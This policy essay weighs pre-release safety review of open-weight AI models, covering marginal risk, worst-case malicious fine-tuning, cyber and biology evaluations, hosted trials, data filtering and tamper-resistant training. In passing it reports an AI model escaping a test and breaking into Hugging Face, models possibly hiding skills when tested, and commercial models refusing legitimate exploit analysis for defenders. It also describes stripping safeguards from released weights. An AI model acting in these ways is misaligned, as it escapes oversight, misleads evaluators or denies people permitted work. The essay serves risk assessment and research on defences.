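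The Business Software Alliance (BSA), a trade group of software companies, comes closer to asking for an exemption. BSA's chief executive, Victoria Espinel, urges governments in *Supporting Choice in the AI Model Ecosystem* (2026) to "tie responsibility to conduct, not release". On this view, a bank that lets a model approve loans should answer for how it uses the model, wherever the model came from. BSA was still lobbying in December, when it asked lawmakers to preserve access to open models (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*). But it doesn't reject all rules for developers. In a July letter to the Senate Commerce Committee, BSA (2026) recommended narrowly tailored safeguards for frontier models that pose national security risks.

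Holding users responsible for their conduct works for a bank, which has an address and a regulator, but it does much less to stop criminals who run a model on their own machines. In October researchers at the security company CrowdStrike said that hackers had used DeepSeek's model to attack organisations in 14 countries (Ding and Anderson, *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*). Laws against hacking already applied to these people but did not prevent the reported attacks.

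The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, considers restrictions a greater danger than open models, because they would hold back innovation and leave users dependent on whatever the government favours. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) warns that American rules that penalise open models would hand leadership in them to other countries. The best argument for an exemption is that a domestic review takes American developers time and money, while users can download a Chinese model instead. The size of that burden depends on where the threshold lies. A company that trains a model with 10^25 operations has already spent millions of dollars on computing, and could probably afford a few weeks of testing. A university group could not afford that, but would rarely reach the threshold.

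Cato also cites a study from January 2026 in which open models reached more than 90 percent of the performance of closed ones. This weakens the case for an exemption, because the reasons for testing closed models also apply to open models that are nearly as capable.

Many supporters of open models would profit from their spread. Shepard (2026) points out that wider adoption could increase sales of Nvidia's chips. CNA's *Nvidia, Microsoft and other tech giants back open-source AI models* reports that the chief executives of Microsoft and Palantir have argued that open models in customers' own data centres help to control costs. BSA represents companies that build products on both open and closed models, and cheaper models lower their expenses.

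### How much risk a release adds

A more technical argument for exemption is that a release should be judged only by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to what already exists. If a criminal can already get the same help from a search engine or an older model, holding back the new one achieves nothing. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues turned this into a procedure in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). An assessor names a specific threat, establishes how serious it is without open models and how well existing defences work, then asks how much risk an open model would add and how easily people could defend against that added risk.

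How much an open model's release adds depends heavily on which model it is compared with. In Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 built nearly as many working exploits as Mythos Preview, so its release arguably added little to what AI could already do. But Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview to selected organisations, so for an ordinary criminal the relevant comparison is with the best model they could use the day before GLM-5.3 came out. Even a closed model that anyone can use is an imperfect comparison, because its developer can refuse requests and close accounts.

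Small increases in risk can also add up to a large one. Suppose reviewers object only if a model raises attackers' success rate by more than five percentage points over the best model already available. Ten releases that add four points each would all pass, and together they would raise the success rate by 40 points. Reviewers could notice this by also comparing each model with the best one available on a fixed date, such as the start of the year. But blocking the tenth release would prevent only four points of the increase. To prevent the rest, governments would have had to block the earlier releases too, including those from abroad.

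In 2024, NTIA found too little evidence of marginal risk to justify restrictions. CrowdStrike's finding adds evidence of misuse but doesn't show what the hackers would have achieved with a different model. Better evidence would come from giving comparable groups the same task, some with the new model and some with only older tools. Nobody can claim that a model's marginal risk is small without measuring it, which is a reason to test open models.

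### Whether openness favours defenders

The signatories of the July letter argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. Their best example is the attack on Hugging Face, whose investigators turned to the Chinese model GLM-5.2 after closed models refused much of the work. Hugging Face explained in a post quoted by Brookings that the safeguards on Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable treated analyzing an exploit the same as launching one. OpenAI had reduced refusals in the model that carried out the attack. The safeguards on commercial models therefore hindered the victim and did nothing to stop the attack.

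The incident is a strong reason to give defenders access to capable models, but a weaker reason to exempt those models from review. A developer could vet security teams in advance and give them a version with fewer refusals. Mishcon de Reya recommends this kind of tiered access, with real accountability, although it also says that running open weights locally is currently the only reliable way to do some authorised security work. Z.ai had released GLM-5.2 only in mid-June, so a 30-day hold could also have kept it from the investigators when they needed it in July.

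Whether attackers or defenders gain more from the same model depends on who can act on its output faster. An attacker needs only one weakness and can reuse an exploit many times, while a defender has to cover every weakness. But a software company can search its own code before publishing it, and a single fix can protect millions of customers. This advantage shrinks when customers install updates slowly. A browser that updates itself is much easier to protect than hospital equipment running ten-year-old software.

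Amodei thinks broad access is at least as likely to favor attackers as defenders. His main example is biology, where he worries that a capable model could help someone turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, long before anyone could develop and distribute a vaccine. Open access to the model would not remove that delay. The argument that open access helps defenders is therefore stronger for software than for biology, and reviewers could set different thresholds for the two.

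### Treating open and closed models alike

Amodei calls for mandatory testing of every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. He describes open models without dangerous capabilities as "a public good", and welcomes recent industry proposals to test the most capable models regardless of openness or country of origin.

The main advantage of equal coverage is that nobody has to settle the dispute about openness before reviewing a model. Equal coverage also avoids giving developers a reason to publish weights just to escape review, as a mandatory system that exempted open models could do. Publishing the weights is the one form of release that nobody can undo. A voluntary system such as the American one creates little such incentive.

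Critics reply that the same rules can burden some developers more than others. The law firm Mishcon de Reya calls Anthropic's position defensible in principle, but says that a well-funded laboratory can bear the costs more easily than a small open-source team. A sensible threshold that exempts less capable models would address much of this objection, but the firm thinks AI companies should not set it alone.

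Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the outcome. Cybernews reports that the financial company Revolut cut its coding costs by 90 percent after moving 2,000 engineers from Anthropic's and OpenAI's products to Chinese open-weight models. In Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute says that many of these companies' views on safety are "very genuinely held", but that the companies are vulnerable to cheaper competitors. A rule that delayed or discouraged open releases would help these companies, but it would also impose tests on their own models. Google and OpenAI, which face the same competition, both signed the July letter, though Axios notes that they did so late. Commercial interests alone don't predict each company's position, and they aren't evidence of whether the tests would work.

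### Asking more of open models

Guillaume Princen, who runs Anthropic's international business, has said that open-weight models carry "more risk by definition". Amodei writes more cautiously that they potentially pose a higher risk because they are hard to monitor and impossible to withdraw. If so, an open-weight model and a closed one with the same test result should not always receive the same decision.

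A weakness that reviewers miss could do far more damage in an open model than in a closed one. Suppose it lets criminals do $1 million of damage a month. If the developer of a closed model discovers and fixes it after two months, the damage is $2 million. With open weights, criminals can continue until their targets have protected themselves, and if this takes two years, the damage is $24 million. A reviewer who would accept a 12 percent chance of missing the weakness in the closed model should accept only a 1 percent chance in the open one. The ratio would be smaller if the closed model's developer failed to notice the misuse, and the reviewer would also have to consider the benefits of open weights, which last just as long.

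Opponents can object that a stricter standard might amount to a ban, since perhaps no capable open model would pass if reviewers required safeguards that survive every attempt to remove them. The standard would have to be one that developers can meet, for instance by leaving a dangerous skill out of the model. Some Chinese developers have already tried this. Tencent reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 model before releasing it in November, and Moonshot did something similar with Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to Ding and Anderson. Alibaba presented its latest flagship Qwen model without publishing the weights. These companies acted while their government was planning to restrict exports of AI tools for cyberattacks, so their caution may not have been entirely voluntary.

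A government can apply the same coverage threshold to open and closed models and still require stronger evidence of safety before anyone publishes weights. This would keep the main advantage of Amodei's proposal, which is that developers could not avoid review by making a model open. The stronger evidence requirement would account for mistakes lasting longer with open models. Reviewers would then have to establish what an open model can do after someone has retrained it. Testing the version the developer submits does not show this.

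## What a reviewer tests when anyone can modify the model

In 2025, before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss, OpenAI tested it with written questions about the stages of creating a biological threat. The model scored zero because it refused to answer, so a reviewer could not tell from that score how much it knew. OpenAI then trained a copy to comply with such requests and to get better at biology. According to Wallace, Watkins and colleagues' *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), the copy scored above the human expert baseline of about 20 percent.

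Tests of a model as shipped don't separate what it can do from what it is willing to do. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index of how reliably models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones, including when users try common tricks. A company can use this score to choose a model for its customers, but the score is much less informative about what a criminal could do with an open-weight model, because people can remove safeguards from public weights. CAISI, the US testing body, makes the same point about its own refusal tests in *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). Those tests cover only misuse through prompts, so they give a lower bound on how easily someone can misuse the model.

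A fuller review would define the threat, measure the model's skills, estimate what the model could do after hostile modification, and compare that with what already available models can do.

### Defining the threat

Reviewers have to specify who might cause which harm, and with what resources, because nobody can test whether a model is "dangerous" in general. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models names four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; large cyberattacks; manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers; and loss of human control over the model. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) describes a system that links 19 public benchmarks to specific harms, and those harms to the four risks. The link between benchmark and harm is important because a benchmark measures a skill, and reviewers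 need a reason to think that someone would need that skill to do the harm.

The attacker's resources determine how hard reviewers should try to make the model dangerous. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker who could not have built a model like gpt-oss from scratch but had technical expertise, the ability to collect specialised data, and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. In biology, they were mainly concerned with the model helping novices. OpenAI rates a model's biological capability as "High" if it could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

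A person can misuse a model that someone else has modified. Wallace and colleagues argue that their test gives an upper bound on the help a novice could get, because assembling some of their training data probably took more expertise than a novice would have. But an expert could modify the model and publish the result, and a novice would only have to download it.

### Measuring the model's skills

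Cyber skills are the easiest dangerous skills to test realistically, because testers can build a target and let the model attack it. In July, UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 on a benchmark of 41 real flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. For each flaw, the model had to build the most powerful exploit it could. K3 never managed to run code of its choosing on the target, while the leading models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. In AISI's 32-step simulated attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models.

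K3 nevertheless completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The two institutes concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself if someone directed it to and gave it initial access. Real networks are harder targets in some respects, because the simulation was designed with a route to the goal and doesn't penalize the model for actions that would set off an alarm.

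*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) finds that biology has no single evaluation equivalent to the simulated network used for cyber. Testers mostly ask written questions. For one set, OpenAI had scientists write down laboratory procedures they had used themselves that were not available online, then introduce errors for the model to diagnose. Twelve experts with doctorates answered some of the same questions for comparison. On a test of troubleshooting virology experiments, leading models score about 52 percent and experts about 22 percent.

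These scores show that a model can answer questions whose answers are hard to look up, but they don't show that a novice could use it to grow a virus. Uplift trials come closer to testing this by comparing people who have the model's help with people who have only other tools. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* rates Anthropic's trials with experts as the most relevant to risk, but notes that they are not standardised.

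Tests of autonomous action examine what a model does when it pursues a goal for a long time with little supervision. The Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) tests whether a model can copy itself to other machines, known as self-replication, and adds a scenario in which resources are scarce. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes audits of whether Beam attempts misaligned actions when it has the opportunity. The report treats loss of control as critical if operators can no longer reliably observe, steer or stop the model. Anyone can operate an open-weight model, including someone who removes the controls on purpose.

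OpenAI left self-improvement, one of the three dangers it tracks under its framework, out of the gpt-oss study. Wallace and colleagues thought the model was far from a dangerous level and that a little extra training would not get it there. That was reasonable for gpt-oss in August 2025. After the summer of 2026, when an OpenAI model escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, reviewers would need better evidence before leaving out autonomous action.

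### Estimating the worst case: the gpt-oss study

In a worst-case fine-tuning test, evaluators train the model towards harmful skills themselves and then measure the result. OpenAI calls this malicious fine-tuning. It tested a near-final version of the larger of the two gpt-oss models, using the training system it uses for its own reasoning models. The researchers first produced a copy that refused almost no unsafe requests and kept its general abilities. They then trained separately for biology and cybersecurity.

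The researchers had the model practise specialist biology questions while using a web browser. For cybersecurity, they gave it 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player must break into a program to find a hidden piece of text. They kept the professional-level challenges for the final test.

The researchers mainly compared the modified gpt-oss with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had already judged to be below its High level in both fields. For the biology tests, they used a version of o3 that complied with harmful requests. They used the ordinary version for the cyber tests because it rarely refused those tasks. In biology, they also compared the modified gpt-oss with the open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

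| Test of the modified gpt-oss | Compared with o3 | Compared with open models |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's four biology tests | One point better on one, worse on three | Generally the best, often by little |
| SecureBio's four biology tests | About equal on average | 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing |
| Professional capture-the-flag | Worse | Not compared |
| Simulated networks | Neither solved any without hints | Not compared |

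Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a small amount of biological capability to what was already public but would not significantly advance the frontier. The results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

The study makes gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to its rivals because the researchers compared the worst version of their own model with other open models they had not fine-tuned. Suppose a new model scores 55 after hostile training and an older one scores 38 without it. The new model seems to add 17 points, but if the older model would have reached 52 with the same training, the real difference is 3. Other weaknesses make gpt-oss look less dangerous. The researchers used fairly small training sets and simple tools, and they acknowledge that a determined attacker might get more out of the model than they did.

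After the cyber training, scores on the professional challenges rose slightly, but within the margin of error. The original model had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. Most of its failures were general, such as managing time badly or giving up too early on a promising approach.

Later work gives reason not to generalise from this. *CyberFactory* (2026) reports that further training raised an open-weight Qwen model's success rate on a cybersecurity benchmark from 29.6 to 58.1 percent, ahead of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K2.7. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, GLM-5.3's gains in coding and agentic work came solely from Z.ai's fine-tuning of GLM-5.2, whose weights had been public since June. In CAISI's July tests of building exploits, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4 percent and Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 57.2 percent. By September, GLM-5.3 almost matched Mythos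 Preview in Anthropic's own test, which counted complete exploits.

Within about two months, fine-tuning had made GLM-5.2 a much better attacker. Z.ai knew the model better than any outsider and may have spent more on it than OpenAI's imagined attacker could. Still, a reviewer who had trained GLM-5.2 on a few hundred exercises and seen little improvement could easily have underestimated how good an attacker it would become. Although a large gain in a worst-case test is good evidence of danger, a small one may only mean that the evaluators used the wrong data or stopped too soon.

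### Outside comments and later uses

OpenAI designed the study, trained the models and decided on the release, but outsiders contributed. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on the risks of new biotechnology, ran its four tests with OpenAI. In the acknowledgements, OpenAI thanks SecureBio, the evaluation organisation METR and Daniel Kang, who studies AI agents that exploit software flaws, for their feedback, but doesn't say what they advised.

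Several later works on open-weight models cite the study, including the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) and *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026). These citations don't show that anyone has repeated the training. The *Beam Model Technical Report* uses an approach similar to the comparative half of OpenAI's method. It rates Beam's chemical weapons risk as "Limited" because the model's knowledge is comparable to that of other open-weight models, and also considers a third party's evaluation and the practical obstacles to misuse.

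Because small increases can add up over many releases, Wallace and colleagues advise developers to consider the absolute level of risk as well.

### What outside testers found in Chinese models

CAISI has evaluated Chinese open-weight models since 2025, beginning with DeepSeek's. Its report on GLM-5.2 shows how an outside tester works when the weights are already public. CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran them on its own cloud servers. It compared GLM-5.2 with closed American models whose external filters had been switched off, so that refusals would not hide their skills. It concluded that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, both in general and in cyber skills, but well behind the best closed models. At building exploits, Opus 4.8 scored 38.1 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 40.7 percent, almost twice GLM-5.2's score.

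To combine many tests into one scale, CAISI borrows a method from school examinations. It gives each model an ability A and each task a difficulty D, and finds the values that best fit the observed successes and failures. On the scale used in its charts, the chance p that a model solves a task is

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((D − A)/400))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time. A model 400 points better has ten times the odds, or a 91 percent chance. The method lets CAISI compare models that took different tests, but it assumes that one number describes a model's ability across the whole field. A model that is mediocre at most cyber tasks and exceptional at one would get an unremarkable score. Kimi K3's score came from the exploit benchmark alone, so it has a wider margin of error than the others.

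GLM-5.2's refusals depended on how CAISI framed the request. The model refused most of 30 openly malicious cyber requests, even when CAISI used publicly known tricks. It refused none of the ten exploit-building tasks that CAISI presented without a stated malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biological questions more often than the American models did, though less often than other Chinese models.

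According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber or dual-use biology tasks set by SaferAI, a safety non-profit. On these tasks it was a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the cyber benchmark on it. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI concluded that "the frontier of capability is not the frontier of risk", since a slightly weaker model that always complies may be more useful to a criminal than a stronger one that refuses.

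SaferAI and CAISI agree more than their refusal rates suggest. CAISI's openly malicious requests gave the model an obvious reason to refuse, but the model refused none of the exploit-building tasks in either evaluation. SaferAI also used Z.ai's hosted service instead of running the weights itself, and CAISI warns that a hosted service may give different results, especially in tests of safeguards. Neither evaluation shows the worst case, because SaferAI could not retrain the model through the hosted service, and CAISI, which had the weights, did not test a version with the refusals removed.

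CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September and called the model the most cyber-capable open-weight model, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). Fasano and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, used simple techniques in simulated attacks and got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in most attempts, while the same techniques failed against safeguarded Claude models. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, GLM-5.3's developer, but the finding fits what Irregular found about the model's refusals when it also tested GLM-5.3.

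### Why the results can be wrong

Elicitation is testers' term for bringing out a model's full ability, and weak elicitation makes a model look safer than it is. GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10 percent lower when CAISI left out a prompt that Z.ai recommends for mathematics. AISI says its own set-up probably underestimates open models slightly.

The number of attempts an attacker can make also matters. If K3's true success rate were one in ten, as in the test, someone who ran the simulated attack ten times would have a 65 percent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.9^10). But one success in ten is also compatible with a true rate below 1 percent or above 40 percent. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the modified gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve three quarters of the professional challenges. An attacker searching published code for flaws might be able to make that many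 attempts, but one trying to stay unnoticed on a live network could not.

Tools and instructions that people add after the review are another source of error. *CyberFactory* reports that GLM-5.2 solved 46.5 percent of tasks in 15 minutes each when given instructions on how to analyse software for weaknesses, compared with 43.3 percent in an hour each without them. eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* describes a trial by the company Graphistry in which GLM-5.2 solved 28 of 59 challenges and Claude Opus, running in Graphistry's own software, solved 35. This is weaker evidence about the effect of tools because the two models also differed. Reviewers can test several sets of tools and allow a margin for better ones.

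A model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. It might avoid a forbidden action because the scenario looks artificial, or do worse on a dangerous task than it could. Fine-tuning the model to succeed at dangerous tasks makes hidden skills more likely to show up. Fine-tuning helps less with tests of conduct such as Beam's, which measure what a model does when nobody seems to be watching. Reviewers can make the scenarios more realistic and, with the weights, can look in the model's internal activity for signs that it recognises the test, but neither method can rule the problem out.

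Some scores are too high because the model has seen the answers. OpenAI blocked websites with solutions before letting gpt-oss browse during cyber exercises, and CAISI keeps some tests private for the same reason. GLM-5.2 was 12 points behind Opus 4.8 on a public benchmark of software repairs and 19 points behind on a private benchmark in which models rewrite programs in another language. Prior exposure might explain part of the difference, though the two tests also measure different skills.

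Even an accurate score may be a poor measure of real harm. CAISI's test of sensitive biological questions measures whether the model answers and in how much detail, but not whether the answers are correct. A model that confidently gives wrong instructions would look dangerous on this test but might waste a would-be attacker's time. In cyber tests, AISI cannot always tell whether a model gets stuck because it lacks a hacking skill or because it plans badly over long tasks. The distinction matters for open-weight models because better tools might fix the planning without retraining.

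### What fits into 30 days, and what access it takes

UK AISI and CAISI published their first results on K3 a week after Moonshot launched it, but they ran only a selection of cyber tests because of how the model was hosted. CAISI's broader assessment of GLM-5.2, dated 22 days after the model's release, covered general ability, cyber skills and safeguards, but did not include hostile fine-tuning. A 30-day review could therefore include the usual skill tests and probably a limited worst-case test, if reviewers prepared both in advance.

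| Part of the review | Access needed | Feasible in 30 days? |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals as shipped | Hosted access | Yes |
| Cyber and biology benchmarks | Weights, or hosted access without filters | Yes |
| Autonomous action | Weights, tools and isolated servers | Short scenarios only |
| Hostile fine-tuning | Weights and a training system | Probably, for one or two threats |
| Uplift trials in a laboratory | A version that does not refuse, and volunteers | Unlikely |

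Much of the preparation doesn't depend on the new model. Reviewers can collect training data for a worst-case test once and reuse it. They can also fine-tune the leading open models in advance and compare the new model's worst case with the results. They would have to keep these comparisons up to date. Wallace and colleagues could not include Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking in SecureBio's tests because both came out after the analysis was finished.

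Reviewers need the weights that the developer intends to publish and the settings it recommends. CAISI first reproduced Z.ai's results on two benchmarks to check that it was running GLM-5.2 correctly, which would be a sensible first task for any reviewer. With hosted access, reviewers can test refusals and, if the developer turns off its filters, many skills. They could also fine-tune the model if the developer let them do so on its servers, but the developer could then see what they were testing.

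Few public institutes are likely to have a training system as good as OpenAI's. The developer could do the hostile fine-tuning itself, faster and probably better, but it would have little reason to try hard if success might delay the release. As a compromise, reviewers could choose the threat and the training data, watch the developer carry out the training, and test the resulting model themselves. That model would have to be closely guarded, because a leak from a reviewer's server would put a model trained for harm into circulation. OpenAI did not publish the weights of its modified gpt-oss.

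## What can be required before weights are published

A reviewer who finds that a retrained copy of a model can build working exploits has more options than approving or refusing the release. For instance, the developer could publish a weaker version or offer the model only on its own servers for a while. The Chinese developer DeepSeek similarly wrote in a risk policy published on 3 December 2026 that the question is rarely whether to release a model, but through which channel and under what conditions, according to Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026). National law determines whether a reviewer could order such measures or only recommend them.

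### Between publishing and withholding

| Outcome | What people get | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Publish | The full weights | Nobody can correct a missed danger |
| Publish a smaller or altered version | Weights that lack some of the skill | Others may train the skill back in |
| Host first, publish later | Hosted access, then the weights | The trial does not show what modified copies can do |
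| Vetted users only | Selected organisations get the weights | One leak makes them public |
| Withhold | Hosted access at most | Users lose the benefits of open weights |

OpenAI started with a smaller version when it released GPT-2 in 2019. A smaller model is usually worse at everything, so this approach limits harmless users as well as criminals. Altering a model can target dangerous skills more precisely, as when Tencent reduced the cyber functions of Hy4. But an altered model has new weights, so reviewers have to test it again and, above all, try to restore the weakened skill through further training.

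The alteration also has to come before the first release. People discovered only after the release of Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator, that it could produce child sexual abuse material. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* recounts that copies of the model kept circulating after the original download disappeared.

A developer can give the weights only to vetted users, such as universities and security companies, so that they can study and adapt the model. Meta tried this in February 2023 with its first LLaMA model, which it offered to researchers who applied for access. About a week later somebody posted the weights on a public forum. The risk of a leak grows with the number of recipients. If 50 organisations each have an independent 1 percent chance of a leak in a given year, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 40 percent. It would be safer for recipients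 to work on servers controlled by the developer or a public institute, where they could retrain the model but not copy it.

If the developer withholds the weights, businesses that must keep confidential data on their own machines cannot use the model. Inc. Russia points out that such customers of DeepSeek could still turn to open models from Alibaba, Moonshot and others. If one of those models is comparable, these customers lose little, but withholding also does little for safety. Withholding therefore tends to hurt users most when it improves safety most.

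### What a hosted trial could be worth

Moonshot hosted Kimi K3 for 11 days before publishing its weights. During a hosted trial like this, the developer can see how people use the model, including with tools that no tester thought of, and can still switch it off.

Suppose a model has passed its review, but there is a 2 percent chance that the reviewers missed a danger that causes harm h in each month of use. As in the earlier comparison of a closed and an open model, the harm lasts two months if the developer only hosts the model and 24 months if the weights are public from the start. The expected harm is the probability of the danger multiplied by the harm it would do:

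Hosted only: 0.02 × 2h = 0.04h

Open from the start: 0.02 × 24h = 0.48h

Now suppose the developer hosts the model for two months first, and this trial reveals 80 percent of such dangers. The developer withholds the weights if it finds a danger and publishes them otherwise. Any missed danger causes harm during the two hosted months. If the trial fails to reveal it, the harm continues for the other 22 months:

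Hosted first: 0.02 × 2h + 0.02 × 0.2 × 22h = 0.04h + 0.088h = 0.128h

The trial removes almost three quarters of the harm expected from immediate publication. But the 80 percent is probably optimistic, because a hosted trial cannot reveal a danger that appears only after someone has retrained the model. If half of the missed dangers are of this kind, that half causes no harm during the trial and full harm afterwards, and the total expected harm rises to 0.284h. Criminals who know that the weights will be published in two months also have a reason to wait.

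The biggest omission is the benefit users lose through the delay. Let b be the monthly benefit of having the weights instead of hosted access. Users lose 2b during a two-month trial. They also have a 1.6 percent chance of going without the weights for the remaining 22 months because the trial finds a danger, which adds an average loss of about 0.35b. The trial reduces the expected harm by 0.352h, so it is worthwhile only if h is more than about 6.7 times b. A model that could help someone start a pandemic would easily meet this condition, but a model whose most serious harm is convincing spam might not.

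The result also depends on what other developers do. If a rival publishes an equally useful and dangerous open model after four months, the first model adds four months of exposure instead of 24. Publishing at once then causes expected harm of 0.08h, and the trial lowers this to 0.048h. The same delay would be justified only if the monthly harm were more than 60 times the monthly benefit.

The example also keeps h constant, but h could rise as attackers build better tools, or fall as defenders fix the weaknesses that the model exploits.

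### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the training data

Any safeguard meant to survive download has to be in the weights. One way to do this is to keep the model from learning dangerous material. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this approach in *Deep Ignorance* by training several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch. One learned from ordinary text, and others from text filtered to remove material about dual-use biology, meaning knowledge useful for both medicine and weapons.

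The filter had up to two stages. A program first searched every document for terms from a blocklist, which the researchers had drawn up with another language model. More than 90 percent of the documents contained too few of these terms to need further review. The researchers then used a small classifier, a model trained to sort text, to select which of the remaining documents to remove. This filtering took less than 1 percent of the computation used in training. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the classifier and removed every document flagged by the blocklist, which was 8 to 9 percent of the total.

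The unfiltered model correctly answered about half of the questions on a four-option multiple-choice biology test, where guessing would get a quarter right. The filtered models did worse, but the researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities. They then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the filtered models on biology texts related to biological threats. The models substantially resisted this training for up to 10,000 steps (adjustments of the weights) and 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long as safeguards added after training had lasted.

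This is the best result for any safeguard discussed here, but 300 million tokens is only about 1/1,800 of the models' original training text, and a well-funded attacker could train for much longer. The models were also tiny by 2026 standards. Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many parameters, and a larger model might recover more of the missing knowledge from the text the filter leaves in. The test questions also covered harmless knowledge that tends to accompany dangerous knowledge, so the scores do not directly measure whether someone could use the model to make a weapon.

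Filtering did not stop the models from using dangerous information supplied in a prompt, for instance by a search tool. Anyone who downloads a model can connect it to such a tool, so reviewers should test a filtered model with web access, as OpenAI did when it trained a copy of gpt-oss for biology.

Developers have to filter data before training, so if a reviewer receives a finished model 30 days before release and asks for filtering, the developer would have to start training over. Governments that want filtering would have to announce the requirement before training begins. They would also need a way to check compliance, because nobody can tell from the weights what data a model was trained on. They could either obtain the developer's filtering records or measure how much retraining it takes to bring back the skill that filtering was meant to remove.

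### Why filtering suits biology better than cyber skills

Much of the knowledge needed to make a dangerous virus is specialised. It appears in a limited set of papers and manuals, often alongside the names of particular pathogens and techniques, which makes it easier to filter out of training data. A model without this knowledge can still write good software or translate Finnish.

Cyber skills overlap heavily with ordinary programming skills. A model finds a flaw in a web server using the same understanding of code it needs to fix one. A developer could filter published exploits and hacking manuals from the training data, but the model would still learn how programs work and where they tend to fail. A filter strict enough to remove that understanding would ruin the model as a programming assistant.

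A model can also regain cyber skills through practice. A computer can automatically check whether an exploit works, thousands of times a day, and the model can learn from the successes without being given any text on hacking. Practice in biology is much slower because someone has to carry out the experiments in a laboratory. Z.ai fine-tuned GLM-5.2 into GLM-5.3, which is far more capable at cyberattacks, showing that further training can greatly increase a model's cyber skills.

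Filtering has drawbacks in biology too. *Deep Ignorance* found that filtering did not damage unrelated abilities, but a model that knows little virology is less useful to people who develop vaccines. An AI developer could give vetted laboratories hosted access to an unfiltered version, but would then have to train two models.

### Making a model resist retraining

Ordinary safety training is easy to undo because it changes little inside the model. O'Brien and colleagues quote a 2023 finding by Jain and colleagues that fine-tuning typically adds a thin "wrapper" on top of abilities that remain in place. A little more training can bring those abilities back.

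Developers use tamper-resistant training to try to make the safeguard harder to remove. One method, TAR, simulates attempts to retrain the model and adjusts the weights so that these attempts fail. Another, circuit breaking, changes the model's internal activity when it processes harmful material, so that it can no longer use the information it learned in training. This method is meant to leave the model's activity on harmless material unchanged.

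O'Brien and colleagues report that independent researchers could consistently undo the existing techniques within several hundred steps of fine-tuning, and sometimes fewer. Separate teams led by Che and Qi retested TAR and found that it withstood retraining poorly. It also made the models less fluent and worse at unrelated tasks. Che's team found circuit breaking the most resistant of the methods it compared, so O'Brien and colleagues used it as their main comparison for filtering.

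Only one attacker has to remove a model's safety guardrails and share the result for others to be able to use it. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel) reports that Hugging Face already hosts thousands of versions of advanced open models without their guardrails, including hundreds made from gpt-oss.

Critics say that tamper-resistant designs and "machine unlearning", which tries to erase particular knowledge from a finished model, either weaken useful abilities or are too easy to get around. Özcan and colleagues acknowledge these objections but think it is far too early to dismiss the methods, and they want more investment. That is a good argument for funding the research, but it does not justify relying on these methods in a review today.

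Combining safeguards helps somewhat. In *Deep Ignorance*, circuit breaking offered some protection when the prompt supplied the dangerous information, while filtering alone did not. But no defence in the study withstood an attack that both retrained the model and supplied the information in the prompt. These safeguards can make misuse harder, which may be enough to stop a novice working alone, as long as no expert publishes a modified copy.

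Reviewers could require a result instead of a particular technique. For example, they might specify that a dangerous skill must not return within a billion tokens of hostile training, even if the model can search the web. Developers could then choose their own method, and reviewers could check the result with a worst-case fine-tuning test. Developers could also combine safeguards in the weights with a gradual release. A sample safety framework by METR (2025), based mainly on the EU's code of practice, includes both data filtering and staged access.

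### DeepSeek's policy of December 2026

DeepSeek's policy sets such conditions for the company's own releases. It covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, which are close to the four risks in the EU's code. DeepSeek assesses hosted access and the publication of weights separately, so a model can pass one assessment and fail the other. According to *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026), before publishing any model, the company tests it in all four areas without the guardrails of its hosted service.

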